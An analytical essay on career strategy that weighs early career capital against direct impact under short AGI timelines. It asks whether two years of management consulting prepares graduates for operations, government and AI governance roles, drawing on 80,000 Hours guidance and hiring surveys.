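By December 2023, 80,000 Hours was worried about the opposite error. In *Our new series on building skills* (2024), it explained that it had published a series of articles on useful skills because many readers had come away undervaluing career capital and were choosing jobs for their immediate impact. It thought this was a mistake because a few people in any field have far more impact than the rest, and building career capital is one of the main ways to become one of them. It said most young people should put career capital first.

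This was a partial return to breadth. The eight skill sets 80,000 Hours recommended included organisation-building, communicating ideas, and software, which are useful for many problems, as well as expertise relevant to a top problem. It still believed that people could often build career capital in jobs that did good directly, so it was not reversing its 2017 preference for narrow experience.

I think the correction overshot for some readers, mainly because they misunderstood it. "Build career capital that is relevant to your problem" is easily remembered as "work on your problem now". Ngo had warned in 2019 that 80,000 Hours' headline phrases influenced people more than its detailed advice did. But 80,000 Hours gave no figure for how many readers had made the mistake, and Adekoya and colleagues reported contrary evidence from the 2020 EA Survey, in which about two community members were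 prioritising career capital for every one prioritising immediate impact. The survey covers a different group and an earlier year, so both accounts could be true.

### What the choice depends on

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a person is to stay in their chosen field, and what their experience would be worth if they left. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that broad experience makes someone's later work worth 6 units in any field, while narrow experience makes it worth 10 in its own field and 2 elsewhere. If *p* is the chance of staying in the field, the expected value of their work with narrow experience is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*, which is more than 6 when *p* is above 50%.

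Better fallback options lower the threshold, and a weaker job offer raises it:

| Narrow option | Value in its field | Value elsewhere | Chance of staying needed to beat broad experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong offer, poor fallback | 10 | 2 | Above 50% |
| Strong offer, better fallback | 10 | 4 | Above 33% |
| Weaker offer, poor fallback | 7 | 2 | Above 80% |

Hutchinson and Todd were mostly thinking of strong offers with good fallbacks, such as a top think tank or graduate study in machine learning, while Ngo was thinking of the many graduates who can't get such offers. lexande's objection lowers *p*, because people leave a field when they can't find work in it as well as when they change their minds. The example also favors consulting by assuming that broad experience is equally useful everywhere.

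80,000 Hours accepted part of this in its 2021 article on career capital. It thought specialisation was often worth the risk, especially for people who kept some backup options, but made an exception for people early in their careers or very unsure of their path.

The value of preparation also depends on how urgent the work is. Suppose that each year's delay reduces the value of later work by 20%. After two years of preparation, that work keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its value, so the preparation must make it about 1.56 times as valuable to break even. Ngo would call 20% too high, because he thought work in the first few years was worth little compared with what came later.

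The gain also has to be measured against the job the person would otherwise have taken, which teaches them something too. In 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, *How to get good at something useful* compares two years at a nonprofit with two years at Deloitte followed by a move to a nonprofit. It argues that the Deloitte route makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior nonprofit job. For a graduate with no nonprofit offer, Deloitte may well be better than whatever else is available.

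### If advanced AI arrives soon

Urgency became more important to 80,000 Hours in 2025. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do almost any job that can be done on a computer. The organisation thought companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. Bowerman suggested that readers consider work that would have an impact sooner, whatever problem they worked on, though he didn't think everyone should move into AI. Some commenters objected to the new focus. One, who worked on AI full-time, thought a central EA organisation shouldn't commit to a single cause when it was so uncertain which cause was most important.

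80,000 Hours still encouraged young people to build career capital. In *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, Todd reasoned that even if AGI came in three to five years, unusually good opportunities to help would probably continue for another one to ten. He therefore advised people to plan for the next 4 to 15 years, and also to prepare for AGI not arriving. He thought people under 24 should typically focus on career capital and people over 30 on using the skills they had, while those in between could do either. He expected most beginners to need one to three years to gain relevant skills.

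Todd's rule of thumb was that a year spent becoming 30% more productive, compared with whatever else the person would have done, is probably a good deal. The 2026 guide applies it to a horizon of only five years. One year of preparation followed by four years at 1.3 times normal output gives 5.2 years' worth of work, slightly more than the 5 from starting immediately.

The same calculation makes a two-year consulting job harder to justify. If someone has five years available, the remaining three would have to be about 67% more productive to make up for the two spent preparing. With 15 years available, the required gain is only about 15%. These figures assume that the preparation does no good in itself. They also assume that every year matters equally, which 80,000 Hours doubts. It expects the most important moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key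 treaties, and so thinks people should try to be in a good position before then. The type of work also matters. Movement-building has compounding returns and is more urgent, while for AI alignment research, the total done before AGI matters most.

In his May 2026 interview, Todd described three possibilities: AI that can do AI research within a couple of years, the same thing in the early 2030s, or a plateau that might last decades. Some people argue for acting as if the fastest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it. Todd replied that a student may not have graduated by then. He said that someone with ten years' experience in government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate, so most young people should plan for a somewhat slower scenario. His example supports patience, but not consulting in particular, because the person spends the ten years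 in the field where they hope to have influence.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about long preparation. When it announced the skills series, it said someone's decision about whether to do a machine learning PhD didn't depend much on when they expected AGI. Todd's later examples of worthwhile detours were shorter or closer to the work: finishing college, a master's in machine learning, or an entry-level policy job. The 2026 guide lists consulting among the prestigious options that are often "an expensive form of procrastination". It suggests readers ask whether they would still want the job if they could never tell anyone they had done it.

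Todd does not think such graduates should give up on office work altogether for fear of automation. In the interview he said it made little sense to tell a student who could get into consulting to become a plumber, because the gap between the two kinds of job is still large. He would point that student towards office work that is harder for AI, such as jobs that depend on management or social skills. Consulting can teach both, but a final-year student who accepts an offer now may not finish a two-year stint until three years from now. On a five-year horizon, that leaves only two years to use those skills.

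## Does consulting prepare people for AI governance, government and operations?

Consulting skills are most useful in operations, the work that keeps an organisation running, such as hiring, finance, legal matters and internal systems. They are less useful in government and least useful in AI policy research. In 2019, 80,000 Hours similarly thought that consulting most benefited people heading for practical jobs in operations or government. AI safety organisations have grown since then, and the jobs their leaders say they struggle to fill suit senior consultants better than graduates who leave consulting after two years.

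### Operations

Operations jobs at small organisations are varied. 80,000 Hours' *Business Operations Associate / Specialist* (2026), a job advertisement from May, lists possible duties that include planning the annual retreat, fitting out a podcast studio, equipping remote staff and covering for other teams when they are short-staffed. A former consultant's practice in communication and problem-solving helps with such varied work, as does having seen how several industries work.

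80,000 Hours' main doubt in 2019 was that consultants learn operations in the wrong setting. Most analysts at top firms help large organisations improve existing systems. Most of the employers 80,000 Hours recommended were academic institutes or nonprofits with under 50 staff, and they needed someone to set systems up and then run them. For example, an analyst might spend two months redesigning a bank's recruitment process and leave before anyone has used it, whereas the operations manager at a nonprofit with 20 staff writes the job advertisement, books the interviews and handles complaints.

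Junior consultants also get little practice managing people, whereas even junior staff at a nonprofit often manage volunteers or freelancers. 80,000 Hours thought people learn management largely by doing it, though good mentors help, and a badly run nonprofit won't have good mentors.

The point about size is weaker now. 80,000 Hours had about 55 staff when it placed the advertisement, 15 of them in operations, and expected to grow to about 100. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, its current review of senior management and operations careers, mentions an AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 in a year. Organisations of this size have existing systems to improve as well as new ones to build.

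But the best preparation for rapid growth is having managed it before. 80,000 Hours describes a top candidate as someone who led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, wanted a head of operations who had ideally taken a start-up from about 10 employees to 50, according to a recruiter's listing, Jack & Jill's *Head of Operations*. A start-up is therefore the main alternative to consulting for anyone heading into operations. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which summarises what 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said about hiring, mentions start-ups several times as a good place to learn operations but doesn't mention consulting.

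Senior consultants have a stronger case. One expert told 80,000 Hours that a chief operating officer often does what other industries hire strategy consultants to do, working out what is happening and how to improve it, but stays to carry out the changes. 80,000 Hours counts senior roles in strategy consulting as useful experience, especially for people who have worked in small teams. It also reports that in two surveys, AI safety organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, including chiefs of staff, who take work off a chief executive or another leader. Someone who leaves McKinsey after two years hasn't held a senior role there and won't be an obvious candidate for these posts.

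Two years of consulting qualifies someone for a job like the specialist post 80,000 Hours advertised in May. It ideally wanted at least two years' experience, which could come from "another generalist role such as consulting, communications, project management, or community building", so two years spent organising local groups would also count. The associate post on the same team required no experience, so a graduate could apply without going into consulting first. They might not give up much money at the start. 80,000 Hours offered $111,295–143,704 in Washington across the two levels, while the Big 3 were paying new US graduates $135,000–140,000 in 2025. However, an associate would probably start near the bottom of 80,000 Hours' range, and pay in consulting rises steeply later.

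AI safety organisations advertise few jobs this junior. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found that only about four of the 69 jobs (6%) open at eight organisations on 17 June were accessible to people early in their careers. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. These figures cover all kinds of work and leave out unadvertised jobs. Graduates who can't find a post can still practise. *Operations in AI Safety*, written by a practitioner, advises beginners to "just go organise stuff", whether or not it relates to AI.

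People who get in early can rise quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that many organisations train and promote junior staff because they struggle to find experienced outsiders who understand their thinking. One expert would accept a candidate with several years' less management experience if they could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy.

A consultant's biggest gap may be knowledge of AI safety. 80,000 Hours says experienced applicants often fail early in the hiring process because they haven't shown enough of it. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will make different decisions about money and staff from an ordinary nonprofit, and its members may be too busy to teach a newcomer why. Well-defined jobs, such as building HR or IT systems, usually require less of this knowledge.

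This gap looks fairly easy to close. Several leaders who answered the 2025 survey told 80,000 Hours that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for people with one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research. Convincing an employer may be harder than learning the material. The 13 professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields including consulting, called entering AI safety the most complicated career move they had made. Employers often find senior candidates through trusted referrals and conferences, and most consultants start without those contacts.

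### Government

80,000 Hours has been less consistent about government. In 2019 it wrote that consulting was most relevant for entering government, but added that the context was still "pretty different" unless the consultant specialised in public policy. The 2015 report listed policy and the civil service among the common exits for consultants. But the current profile, *AI policy in the US government*, doesn't include consulting among the useful kinds of experience, which are relevant degrees, jobs that show knowledge of the subject, and earlier work in government or politics.

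Its absence makes sense. Someone advising a senator on an AI bill has to know roughly how AI systems work, which agency would enforce the bill and whose support it needs. The senator also has to trust them, because politicians don't have time to become experts on most issues and rely on people they know. Consulting is decent practice for briefing busy people and working with those who disagree, but it teaches little about how Congress passes a bill or how an agency writes a rule unless the clients are public bodies. Public-policy projects transfer best, since a consultant who spent a year helping a federal agency buy AI systems would learn much of this.

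US federal spending on management advisory services fell by 19% in the 2025 fiscal year, to its lowest level in five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Consultants Hurt as Civilian Agencies Lower Annual Spending* (2026). Spending fell by a third at civilian agencies, to $26 billion, but by only 1% at the Defense Department, to $24 billion. Junior consultants also have little say over their projects, so someone who joins a general consulting firm hoping for government work may not get any.

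The direct routes put people inside the institutions from the start, but they have drawbacks too. According to 80,000 Hours, congressional staffers often begin in one member's office and later move to a committee, where they write more legislation. The hours are often long, the job is insecure, and it ties the staffer to one party, which consulting doesn't. Fellowships offer funding, training, mentors and contacts, and 80,000 Hours rates them among the best ways in, but many require an advanced degree. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, so a foreign graduate may find a think tank or a consulting firm more realistic.

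80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. It thinks the civil service could suit people who have already built a lot of relevant career capital elsewhere. Some consultants could take this route, but two years advising sewage companies wouldn't be relevant enough.

Initiative can make up for a lack of credentials. In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours describes Elena, who was working on pandemic prevention at the White House at 21. As a student on a technical degree with little experience, she drove to Washington one summer, slept on a friend's couch and had coffee with every contact she had made. One of those meetings led to an internship in the executive branch. Todd calls her case extreme, and he doesn't say how many people have tried the same thing without getting a job.

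Another drawback is that two years in consulting would take about as long as getting the experience that AI policy employers want. The leaders who answered the 2025 survey told 80,000 Hours that one to three years of general policy experience was plenty for someone to start having an impact in AI policy. I think consulting makes sense as a route into government mainly for people who have an offer from a public-sector practice, or whose applications for fellowships and staff jobs have failed.

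### AI governance

AI governance includes both research on what governments and companies should do about AI and running the organisations and programmes that support this research. Consulting prepares people fairly well for running the programmes but poorly for the research.

A policy researcher has to know the subject. *Technical governance*, another 80,000 Hours career profile, says most policy organisations are short of staff with technical skills, such as the ability to follow a machine learning paper or judge a report on a model's capabilities, and that there are far more jobs requiring these skills than people qualified to fill them. Consulting rarely teaches these skills.

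MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that the main gap in governance is people who understand policy and have worked in government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and they couldn't learn much of this from reading alone. Only a minority of the interviews were about governance, so the evidence is weaker than the total of 23 suggests.

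MATS Research also found that governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. Consultants get plenty of practice at this. One with a technical degree could be good at helping to "bridge" technical and policy conversations, a skill that several experts told 80,000 Hours was one of the most useful in technical governance.

For most would-be researchers, though, a research fellowship is a better first step. In 2019, Todd suggested that a year at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) might be a better signal than a corporate year, but this was only an impression. The 2025 survey gives it some support, since several leaders recommended GovAI's fellowships to 80,000 Hours as preparation for AI safety jobs, although they weren't comparing the fellowships with consulting. They also strongly advised applicants to publish their work,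 which a research fellow can usually do, while a consultant's best work tends to be confidential. The think-tank job that Hutchinson recommended has the same advantage.

Programme managers design and run fellowships, workshops, events and publications. They propose a strategy, decide what would count as success and carry out the plan, and much of this resembles a consulting project. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested. Research managers plan projects and support the people working on them. They typically need some knowledge of the research, but less than the researchers have. I think a former consultant has a better chance in these jobs than anywhere else in AI governance, provided they learn enough about the field to judge which projects are worth running.

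Consultants may be able to gain some of this knowledge before they resign. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that part-time contracting was an underused option that lets an organisation see someone's work before offering them a permanent job. A consultant would need the firm's permission and some free time, and people working 60-hour weeks rarely have any.

### Where former consultants have gone

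None of these surveys or interviews compares former consultants with other recruits, either as applicants or on the job. The remaining evidence comes from the careers of people who have made the move. Helen Toner, for example, worked in consulting, then took research jobs at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy before moving into AI policy. She became director of strategy at CSET and later joined OpenAI's board. It is hard to say how much consulting contributed to her later success.

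Wider figures come from Consultants for Impact, which announced in May 2024 that it had advised hundreds of consultants over five years and supported more than 30 career transitions. Elsewhere, it says it has advised over 500 individually. Its network has since grown to more than 1,000 professionals according to Impactpool's *CFI*, a profile on a job site, and more than 1,500 according to Idealist's *Consultants for Impact*, a more recent profile on another site. The Idealist profile lists Anthropic, the research organisation RAND, GiveWell, the World Bank and two animal charities among the places these consultants have gone. It doesn't include their names, their roles or the number who went to each employer, so a job at Anthropic could be in sales.

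The 6% you get by dividing 30 by 500 isn't a success rate, because the network also helps prospective and former consultants, so some of the 500 may not have been trying to leave a firm. Others may have moved later, or without telling anyone. To calculate a success rate, the network would have to follow everyone who started looking for a high-impact job in a particular year and record where they ended up.

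The 30 transitions also don't show that consulting or the network caused the moves. Consultants for Impact prioritizes people who are highly committed to having an impact and already at a turning point in their careers, many of whom might have moved anyway. It argues for hiring consultants partly because they are "pre-vetted", since firms often have over 100 applicants per place. That selectivity gives an employer a good reason to interview a former consultant, but it doesn't show what they learned in the job. The network also names five former consultants who became successful senior figures in EA, including Joan Gass and Zach Robinson, but doesn't say how many others tried.

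In July 2026 Business Insider reported that consultants had found an unlikely new career path in "policing AI". It quoted Namaan Mian, chief operating officer of Management Consulted, a firm that helps people get consulting jobs: "Anecdotally, the field is gaining popularity." *Consultants have found an unlikely new career path* (2026), Management Consulted's own note on the article, describes growing interest in AI safety and governance careers but gives no figures. It adds that consultants still commonly leave for technology, start-ups, private equity and venture capital. Interest could grow a lot without many more consultants getting AI safety and governance jobs, because most openings require more seniority or specialised knowledge than two years in consulting provides.
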